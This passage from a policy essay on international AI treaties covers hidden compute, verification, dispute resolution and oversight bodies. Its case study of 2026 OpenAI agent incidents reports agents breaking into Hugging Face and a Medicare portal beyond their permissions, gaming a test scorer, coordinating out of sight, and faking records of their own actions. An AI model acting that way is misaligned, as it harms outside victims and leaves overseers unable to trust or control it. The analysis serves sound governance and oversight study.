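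According to Astral Codex Ten, the team calculated that the hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, and gain a decisive advantage. A reader who worked through the model took this to mean about 2044 and was baffled. Without a deal, a racing company in the scenario reaches superintelligence about a year after the point when Plan A's pause would begin. The reader didn't see why the same work would take a cheat more than ten years, especially when everyone else's research is public.

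A hidden project's speed depends mostly on its computing power. Suppose that a leading company would have used 15% of the world's chips in an open race and that the hidden project has 1.5%. If progress depended only on computing power, the project would need ten years to do what the company could do in one. This understates the project's speed, because ten times as many chips do not make research ten times as fast when some experiments have to wait for the results of others. But the project could not easily buy newer chips, and Plan A would slow the publication of new ideas by restricting research into dangerous algorithms.

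An unexpected breakthrough could make this calculation wrong. One critic pointed out that the human brain may need only about 10^15 FLOP a second, roughly what one H100 provides, so a project with a million chips might find a way to build superintelligence with much less computing. A defender of the estimates replied that such sudden improvements, made with far less computing than the frontier uses, have been rare. That is reasonable, but the history of AI is only a few decades long and includes no period when AI systems did most of the research.

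Better algorithms would weaken both Plan A's safeguards and MAGIC's threshold. Astral Codex Ten expects that hardware no better than a university's will eventually be enough to train a dangerous system, and no government could then be confident that a rival wasn't hiding such a system. Plan A is therefore meant to finish within a decade or two.

### Why Plan A has no joint laboratory

An article in Lawfare proposes merging two of the most successful American and Chinese laboratories, which it says would give both countries less reason to cheat. If the two governments only promised to share their best models, either could hold back a better one. If they jointly owned the best laboratory, each would know that it was at the frontier. That assurance depends on the joint laboratory remaining the best, so each government would still have to look for a hidden competitor.

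AI Futures Project worries more about who would control superintelligence if a single project built it. A handful of people, or possibly one person, could effectively command the only such systems in the world for some months. One member of the team, replying to a critic, agreed that several earlier proposals from AI safety researchers would have concentrated power in this way, and wrote that spreading frontier AI across more companies and countries was meant to prevent it. *AI 2040* compares Plan A with four alternatives, which range from an open race (Plan D) to a halt (Plan S).

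Public research also means more people might notice a problem. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let a model learn new skills while in use. Companies and nonprofits in other countries soon spot the danger. MAGIC's secrecy rules would stop its staff from raising the same alarm.

But AI 2040 concedes that publishing such a discovery would greatly help any hidden project. A joint laboratory could keep dangerous methods secret, at least until someone stole them, and would leave fewer sites to guard. Plan A accepts leaks to cheats because AI 2040 expects them to be short of chips, so its case for many laboratories depends heavily on the estimate that cheats could hide only about 1% of chips.

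### A dispute with nobody to settle it

Plan A's auditors could show what a company was doing in a declared data centre, but the United States and China might still disagree about whether it was allowed. In *AI 2040*, the dispute over continual learning escalates to the American president and Xi Jinping, who threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a joint ban. Under the plan's general rule, countries ban a practice everywhere when a majority, weighted by "bargaining clout", considers it unsafe.

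*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique, argues that this is only half an agreement. Contracts and constitutions limit what the parties may fight over, and the critic cites the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure. Neither government would gladly put its economy at its main rival's mercy without knowing how they would settle a disagreement before one of them used the switch. The critic suspects that no procedure would suit both, because either could be outvoted if other countries had a vote.

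The WTO is an awkward model, though, because its strongest member was able to disable its appeals procedure. The appeals body stopped working in December 2019, after the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. In reply to the critique, one of Plan A's writers said the team had debated how much structure to impose and would accept a better design if someone proposed one. He thought that even without one, governments that could see each other's research and destroy each other's computing would do better than governments that could do neither.

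The critic also argues that no sign of a dangerous AI project would be as clear as a missile launch on radar. The American and Russian governments can each detect the other's launches, and each knows that the other can. Warnings about an AI project would come from a panel of experts who disagreed with one another, and a government might pull the switch for reasons that had nothing to do with AI. For instance, China might calculate that losing the chips would hurt the American economy more than its own.

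A country can also be a poor judge of its own companies. The team's list of ways the plan could fail includes regulators who defer to the companies they oversee and officials who approve a safety case because they want the project to succeed. In those cases the monitoring works, but the people in charge explain away the warning.

The monitoring equipment would also allow a new kind of insider breach. The critic points out that taps on the data centres would let governments read most of what people asked AI systems to do. Limits on keeping users' data would forbid some of this, but a government that ignored them would face nothing as severe as the destruction of its computing.

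### One suspected site, judged in two ways

Suppose that such a deal is in force and American intelligence suspects a closed aluminium smelter in western China. The smelter has stopped selling metal but still draws about 130 megawatts, and an informant has seen crates of server racks. Analysts think it may hold 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would need about 290 days to perform 10^27 FLOP. They put the chance of a forbidden AI project at 60%, but it might instead be a military computing centre or a cryptocurrency mine.

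An article in War on the Rocks illustrates how the parties might begin to reach a common judgment, though it does not offer a blueprint. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would compare tamper-evident records from laboratories and cloud providers with chip inventories. It would also ask for managed access, in which inspectors see what they need while the host protects unrelated secrets. The parties would have agreed in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on the consequences.

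Chinese officials would help to run the secretariat, so naming the informant to it could get him killed. The Americans might therefore hand over only satellite pictures and estimates of power use, which would leave the secretariat with a weaker case than the president's own advisers had.

If checking the inventories, arranging access and reaching a decision took 30 days each, the site could perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in the meantime, a third of Forethought's threshold, which seems tolerable. But a site with 1.5 million chips would cross the threshold before the secretariat had finished these steps, so the secretariat, like ControlAI's commission, would need the power to halt work on suspicion.

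China might also refuse access, but a refusal is weaker evidence of a breach than it looks. As an invented example, suppose that 60 of 100 cases like the smelter are forbidden projects. Governments with a forbidden project refuse inspectors 90% of the time, and innocent governments refuse 40% of the time to protect military secrets. Then 54 guilty and 16 innocent governments would refuse. A refusal would raise the chance of a breach from 60% to 77%, and an attack after every refusal would hit an innocent site almost one time in four. The treaty should therefore make refusal a breach in itself, so that nobody has to infer a breach from it.

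If the American president judged the case alone, he could read the informant's report and decide within days. At 60% confidence, he would be wrong four times in ten. If the smelter turned out to be a military site, Chinese leaders would see an attack on it as an attack on their armed forces.

Plan A's switches would also be of little use to the president, because they destroy declared data centres and leave hidden ones running. After both sides had used them, the smelter would hold a larger share of the remaining computing. The threat of losing its declared computing may deter China from starting a hidden project, but carrying out the threat would not stop one already under way. MSADS would put off-switches on the chips themselves, so they could work at a hidden site. But a careful cheat would divert chips before the deal, and those would probably be too old to have the switches. To stop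 the smelter, he would need sabotage, a missile or a cyberattack on its power supply.

| | Common verdict | A state's own judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Weeks or months, longer if the host refuses access | Days |
| False alarms | Fewer, if inspectors get in | More, since nobody outside the government tests the evidence |
| Escalation | Slower, and the accused can answer | Can begin with an attack on an innocent site |
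| Who must be persuaded | The secretariat, then the parties, including the accused's friends | The head of government and a few advisers |

Real cases support both sides. In September 2007, Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert that it believed to be a nuclear reactor. IAEA inspectors concluded only in May 2011 that the building had very likely been one, and the agency's board found Syria non-compliant the next month. If Israel had waited for that finding, the reactor could by then have been producing plutonium for years. Syria did not retaliate, perhaps because Israel kept quiet and let Syria deny that anything important had been there. But the bombing destroyed much of the evidence that inspectors needed.

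The opposite happened with Iraq. American and British leaders judged in 2003 that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction, while United Nations inspectors had found no stockpiles and wanted several more months to look. The two governments invaded that March, and the American-led search that followed found no stockpiles either. The inspectors' doubts were sound, but they could not stop the two governments from acting on their own judgement.

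Supporters of independent judgment can argue that a state that believes it is in mortal danger will act regardless of any treaty, so a plan might as well prepare for that by keeping sites remote and switches ready. If AI Futures Project's estimates are right, a cheat with 1% of the world's chips would need more than ten years to win. That leaves plenty of time for a 90-day inquiry and even an appeal, which makes the case for a common verdict stronger than usual. If the estimates are badly wrong, because of a breakthrough or a much larger hidden stock of chips, a government might have only weeks to act, and a government that believed this would not wait for the secretariat.

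The treaty could also let a minority of members stop suspicious work at once, as MSADS proposes for its data centres. The halt would lapse unless members reached a common verdict within a fixed period. This would work well at a declared site, where the switches would already be in place and a mistaken halt would waste perhaps a few weeks of computing. The smelter might have no switch, in which case the minority could only demand that China let inspectors in or cut the power.

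## When the laboratory itself is the violator: the 2026 Hugging Face attack

A government can use its own satellites and informants to investigate a suspected hidden site such as the smelter. But if the sanctioned laboratory breaks its rules, most of the evidence is in the laboratory's own records, which its employees are best able to interpret. No laboratory has had a monopoly on frontier AI, but two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 suggest how such a laboratory's violations might be discovered. In both, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into another organisation's computers during internal tests, although no employee had told them to.

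### Who noticed the break-ins

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Between 11 and 13 July the agents being tested attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's security staff detected and stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to investigate, and on 20 July they traced the attack to their own agents. OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July.

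OpenAI said in a presentation at a security conference that it learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that one internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and the security team closed some of the holes and let testing resume. The leaders of that response did not know how significant the May observations were. After Hugging Face removed the agents, the agents kept breaking further into OpenAI's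 own network until 19 July.

In the other incident the victim noticed nothing. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The company discovered the break-in only because, after the Hugging Face attack, it searched its old test and training records for other misbehaviour.

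According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which cites documents that the Australian government later gave to parliament, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an address where members of the public report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, opened the message about a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard of it nine days after OpenAI sent it. Australian officials therefore caused some of the delay, but much less than OpenAI did.

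| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gained access | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| Who noticed first | The victim | OpenAI, in a search of old records |
| OpenAI knew its agents were responsible | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | By 21 July | 10 September |
| Time from access to notice | 8 to 10 days | 84 days |

OpenAI attributed the Australian delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. But Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that OpenAI should have warned the victims much sooner, even with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). He also agreed that the Medicare break-in might have gone undiscovered without the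 company's email. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

Both incidents had a victim who could in principle have raised the alarm. If a sole laboratory skipped a safety test or gave a model abilities that its charter prohibited, no outsider would lose data, so the members would depend on the laboratory's own staff to notice and report it.

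### Which rule would the laboratory have broken?

A treaty that only restricted training would not have covered either incident, and an authorized laboratory would already be allowed to train. A tribunal would need a separate rule on containing AI systems, and the treaty's drafters would have to decide how strict to make it.

A treaty could forbid the laboratory's systems to enter anyone else's computers without consent, whatever precautions its staff had taken. A breach would then be almost as simple to prove as an unlisted plant under the 1946 plan, because Hugging Face's records and OpenAI's admission would be enough. Or the treaty could require the laboratory to take reasonable care. OpenAI could then have pointed to the isolation of its test machines and the repairs it made in early July, while its accusers pointed to the warnings in May. The strict rule avoids that argument, but it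 treats a careful laboratory like a reckless one and might discourage a laboratory from testing its models' hacking skills at all.

A duty to report incidents quickly would be easier to enforce than either. A judge would need only the dates on which the staff recorded the incident and told the victim. If the limit were three days, OpenAI would have met it in the Hugging Face case and missed it by nearly four weeks in the Australian one. ANF Lingen took one day to report its stray uranium. A laboratory could still cheat by delaying its paperwork, so the limit should probably run from the first alert.

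Australia had no such duty in force. The agent broke no current law, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of a news report. The federal police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the affair. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government will create an AI safety regulator and require AI companies to report hacks. But the review sets no reporting rule or starting date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026).

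Officials will also consider a new offence of failing to prevent a model from doing harm. Companies that report promptly would probably get some protection from penalties. This is sensible because the company is often the only witness, and an AI treaty could offer its laboratory the same protection.

### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI agreed on 29 July to an independent investigation. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They took no payment. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report.

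OpenAI gave the team about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' private reasoning, and a copy of the message board the agents had used to coordinate. The team also spoke at some length with nine researchers. To check whether OpenAI had left anything out, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's traffic.

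Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers their test required. The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could persuade it they had found the answers legitimately. OpenAI (2026) had initially said that they broke in to obtain the solutions. About 1,200 agents took part in the discussions and about 700 joined the attack.

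But OpenAI set the limits. It chose the period, from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' earlier misbehaviour in training and their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour, one of which OpenAI had added. The scope left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its planned repairs. A tribunal deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care would have wanted answers on those points.

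The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each set of data. They also could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had withdrawn from use. They had the right to describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their report. They stated that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

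The evidence was not wholly reliable, because the agents had experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious trials, but could not rule out subtler ones. There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

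Someone commenting on a copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted outside investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, and suggested that the law should compel companies to submit to such investigations after serious incidents. METR also wants a fuller inquiry, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It thinks the inquiry should trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would work, which could take weeks or months.

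Investigating such a breach would also be expensive. The investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI supplied free. By October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review its own records.

### What a monopoly would take away

The Australian inquiry that questioned Kwon also heard from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, on the same day. Anthropic's head of safeguards testified that his company had searched for unauthorised contact with Australian government systems and found none. This was only the company's own account, but members of parliament could at least compare the two laboratories' practices. If there were only one laboratory, it could describe its failures as normal for the technology, and nobody with equivalent experience could contradict it.

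Outside experts would also be scarcer. METR has tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it can risk annoying one of them. Evaluators with only one possible client would risk more by annoying it. MAGIC's rule that former staff may not work on similar projects would further reduce the number of knowledgeable outsiders.

Outsiders would also have worse tools. Hugging Face's security team began reconstructing the attack with open-source models. If training above 10^24 FLOP were banned outside the laboratory, victims would have to defend themselves with much weaker models than the laboratory's. Investigators in 2026 could in principle have checked OpenAI's transcripts with another company's model, but under a monopoly the only model capable of checking them might belong to the laboratory under investigation.

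The governments judging the laboratory would also own it. Suppose an agent from Forethought's project had broken into the Medicare portal. Australia, a founding member with perhaps 2% of the votes, would be asking governments that had invested heavily in the laboratory to find it at fault and perhaps halt its work. A decision against the laboratory would reduce the value of every voter's shares, including Australia's.

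A monopoly would also help in some ways. A sole laboratory could more easily pause as OpenAI did after the attack, when it delayed some of its largest training runs, and it would not lose customers over an embarrassing admission. But its managers would still have careers to protect, and they might fear that an admission would give some members a reason to withdraw.

### Responsibility without a court

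Australia's parliament could question an OpenAI executive, and its government can now write laws that the company must obey to do business there. Neither would have the same power over an international organisation.

International law treats organisations as capable of wrongdoing. In 2011 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, finished a set of articles on the responsibility of international organisations. Under Article 4, an organisation commits a wrongful act if an act or omission attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The organisation is responsible for the conduct of its organs and agents when they act in an official capacity and within its overall functions, even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. It must stop any wrongful act and make full reparation for the injury.

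"Agent" in these articles means a person or entity that the organisation has charged with carrying out one of its functions. No court has decided whether an AI agent could be such an entity. A claimant might not need that ruling, because the staff's failure to contain the system would be an omission by the organisation itself.

Identifying the obligation would be harder. The articles set out what follows from a breach, but they do not include rules on how an AI laboratory should behave. An organisation is bound by the treaties it has joined, by general international law and, to some extent, by its own rules. Governments disagree about whether breaking into a computer abroad violates the other country's sovereignty, so the founding treaty would have to impose a duty to contain AI systems. The articles are not a treaty, though the UN General Assembly took note of them and courts may treat them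 as evidence of the law.

A victim would also need a court that could hear the case. Founding treaties and agreements with host states usually give international organisations immunity from national courts, so that no member can control them through its own courts. This immunity can protect serious wrongdoing. In October 2010 cholera broke out in Haiti downstream of a camp of UN peacekeepers, and it killed about 10,000 people. Scientists traced the strain to Nepal, where the peacekeepers had come from. Victims sued in New York, but an American appeals court ruled in August 2016 that the UN was immune. That December the secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, apologised for the UN's role. The UN promised help but did not accept legal liability.

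Some courts have narrowed the immunity of international institutions. The US Supreme Court held in 2019 that the general American statute gives the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for lending to private business, no more protection than foreign governments have. This let people living near an Indian power plant that the corporation had financed try to sue the corporation over its commercial activities, but they lost because the lower courts decided that the case was really about conduct in India. A founding treaty could still grant an AI laboratory wider immunity than the statute does.

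In 1999, the European Court of Human Rights accepted the European Space Agency's immunity, partly because the workers suing it had another reasonable way to pursue their claims. An AI laboratory could offer outsiders something similar, such as a claims board, but a board that the laboratory appointed would not be very independent.

Australia and the laboratory could not sue each other at the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. Under Article 34 of its statute, only states can be parties to contentious cases, which are lawsuits that end in a binding judgment. Certain UN bodies can ask the court for an advisory opinion. These opinions are not normally binding, but a treaty can commit its parties to accept one as decisive, as the UN's convention on privileges and immunities does for disputes between the organisation and its members. An AI institution would need a link to the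 UN before anyone could use that route on its behalf.

Australia could try suing the laboratory's member governments instead, but membership alone does not make a state responsible for what an organisation does. The International Tin Council, which 22 governments and the European Community had set up to stabilise the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985. In 1989 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the members were not liable to creditors for the council's debts.

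The founding treaty could provide its own forum for disputes, as Intelsat's did by letting members take the organisation to arbitration. The law of the sea offers a closer model for a laboratory with a monopoly.

### A regulator with its own mining company

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) declares the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and its minerals, to be the common heritage of mankind. The International Seabed Authority controls mining there. The convention also gives the Authority its own arm, the Enterprise, which is meant to mine the seabed directly. States and private companies can also mine under a contract with the Authority, but a company needs a state to sponsor it.

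The arrangement creates a conflict of interest, since the Authority would license the Enterprise's competitors. An applicant for a contract ordinarily has to propose an area large enough for two mines, and the Authority keeps half of it for the Enterprise or for developing countries. A 1994 agreement, which rewrote much of the mining regime to satisfy industrial countries, reduced the conflict by requiring the Enterprise to have a contract with the Authority and meet the same obligations as other contractors.

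Disputes go to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a panel of 11 judges from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. Under Article 187, a member state can bring a claim that the Authority has broken the convention's rules on seabed mining, exceeded its jurisdiction or misused its powers. A company can sue the Authority over its contract, and a sponsored applicant can challenge the refusal of one. The Authority could also take the Enterprise to the chamber for breaking its contract. Member states must enforce the chamber's decisions as they would a judgment of their own highest court.

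An AI treaty could copy this structure. One organ would issue permits, and a contract would set the laboratory's training limits, containment duties and deadlines for reporting incidents. The permitting organ could sue the laboratory for breach of contract. If that organ failed to act, any member could bring a claim against it before judges whom neither the organ nor the laboratory had appointed. This is more specific than ControlAI's plan for GUARD, which names a commission and a tribunal but leaves open who may sue whom.

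The convention makes the Authority immune from national courts unless it waives its immunity, but lets people sue the Enterprise in any member state where it has an office or does business. Under a similar rule, a company in Hugging Face's position could sue an AI laboratory in an ordinary court, even though it had no contract with the laboratory and therefore no access to the chamber.

Article 189 limits how useful the chamber would be as a template. The chamber may not substitute its own discretion for the Authority's, or rule on whether the Authority's regulations conform to the convention. Judges in an AI chamber with the same limits could decide whether the laboratory had trained a model without approval. If the approving organ had accepted a weak argument that the model was safe, the judges could probably do little unless a member proved a misuse of power. A sole AI laboratory's worst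 mistakes might well involve approvals of this kind.

The seabed regime also has a thin record. The Enterprise has never mined anything, and the chamber is best known for a 2011 advisory opinion on the duties of states that sponsor mining companies. The United States, which would host half of Forethought's data centres, has never ratified the convention, partly because it objected to the regime.

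### Checks inside the laboratory

A court can act only after somebody brings it a case, and the OpenAI incidents suggest that the first evidence will often be inside the laboratory. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, which concerns an American government project, proposes ways to get such evidence to people with the power to act. Technical teams would have to report at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up computing by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a worrying capability from a set list. The reports would go to auditors and risk monitors as well as to the project's leaders.

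If the list had included agents communicating without permission, the OpenAI team that saw this in May would have had to alert several offices at once. The people handling the July outage might then have understood what was happening. But the list is hard to write in advance, because few people would have thought to include an improvised message board.

Staff who disagreed with their managers could use a dissent channel. The proposal borrows from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a panel of three, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews technical objections. A representative could present the case to keep the employee anonymous, and the employee could appeal. Even junior staff could halt a training run through a designated official, who would have no contact with the model so that it could not persuade the official to let the run continue. Longer pauses would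 need more senior approval, and a board of technical experts would make the final decision.

The board would also vote at fixed checkpoints, such as the start of a large training run or the first internal use of a model, and the project could proceed only with a supermajority. At each one, the technical teams would have to show that the next step was safe. The checkpoints were written for training and deployment, and a hacking test with reduced safeguards doesn't fit neatly into any of them, so a treaty should add a checkpoint for dangerous tests.

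Most of these bodies would get their power from American institutions. Congress would give the board its legal authority, and an inspector general, an official who audits a government agency from within, could subpoena documents and report to Congress. An international laboratory has no legislature above it, so the treaty would have to grant the board its powers directly and stop the host state from prosecuting whistleblowers under its secrecy laws. It would also have to specify who appoints the board, since member governments would probably want to choose people who would keep the project moving.

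On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work inside it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Embedded evaluators might have heard about the agents' behaviour in May, whereas METR and Redwood arrived at OpenAI after the damage.

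The value of invited evaluators depends on the terms they work under. A company that invites them can restrict what they see, edit what they publish or ask them to leave. The Australian inquiry recommended that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). A company would find it harder to dismiss experts sent by a government.

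Members of an international laboratory would suspect some of one another's experts of spying. The treaty could let an evaluator report that the laboratory had broken a rule without revealing how its models work. This would reassure members about their secrets, but judges would sometimes need the technical details to decide whether the evaluator was right.
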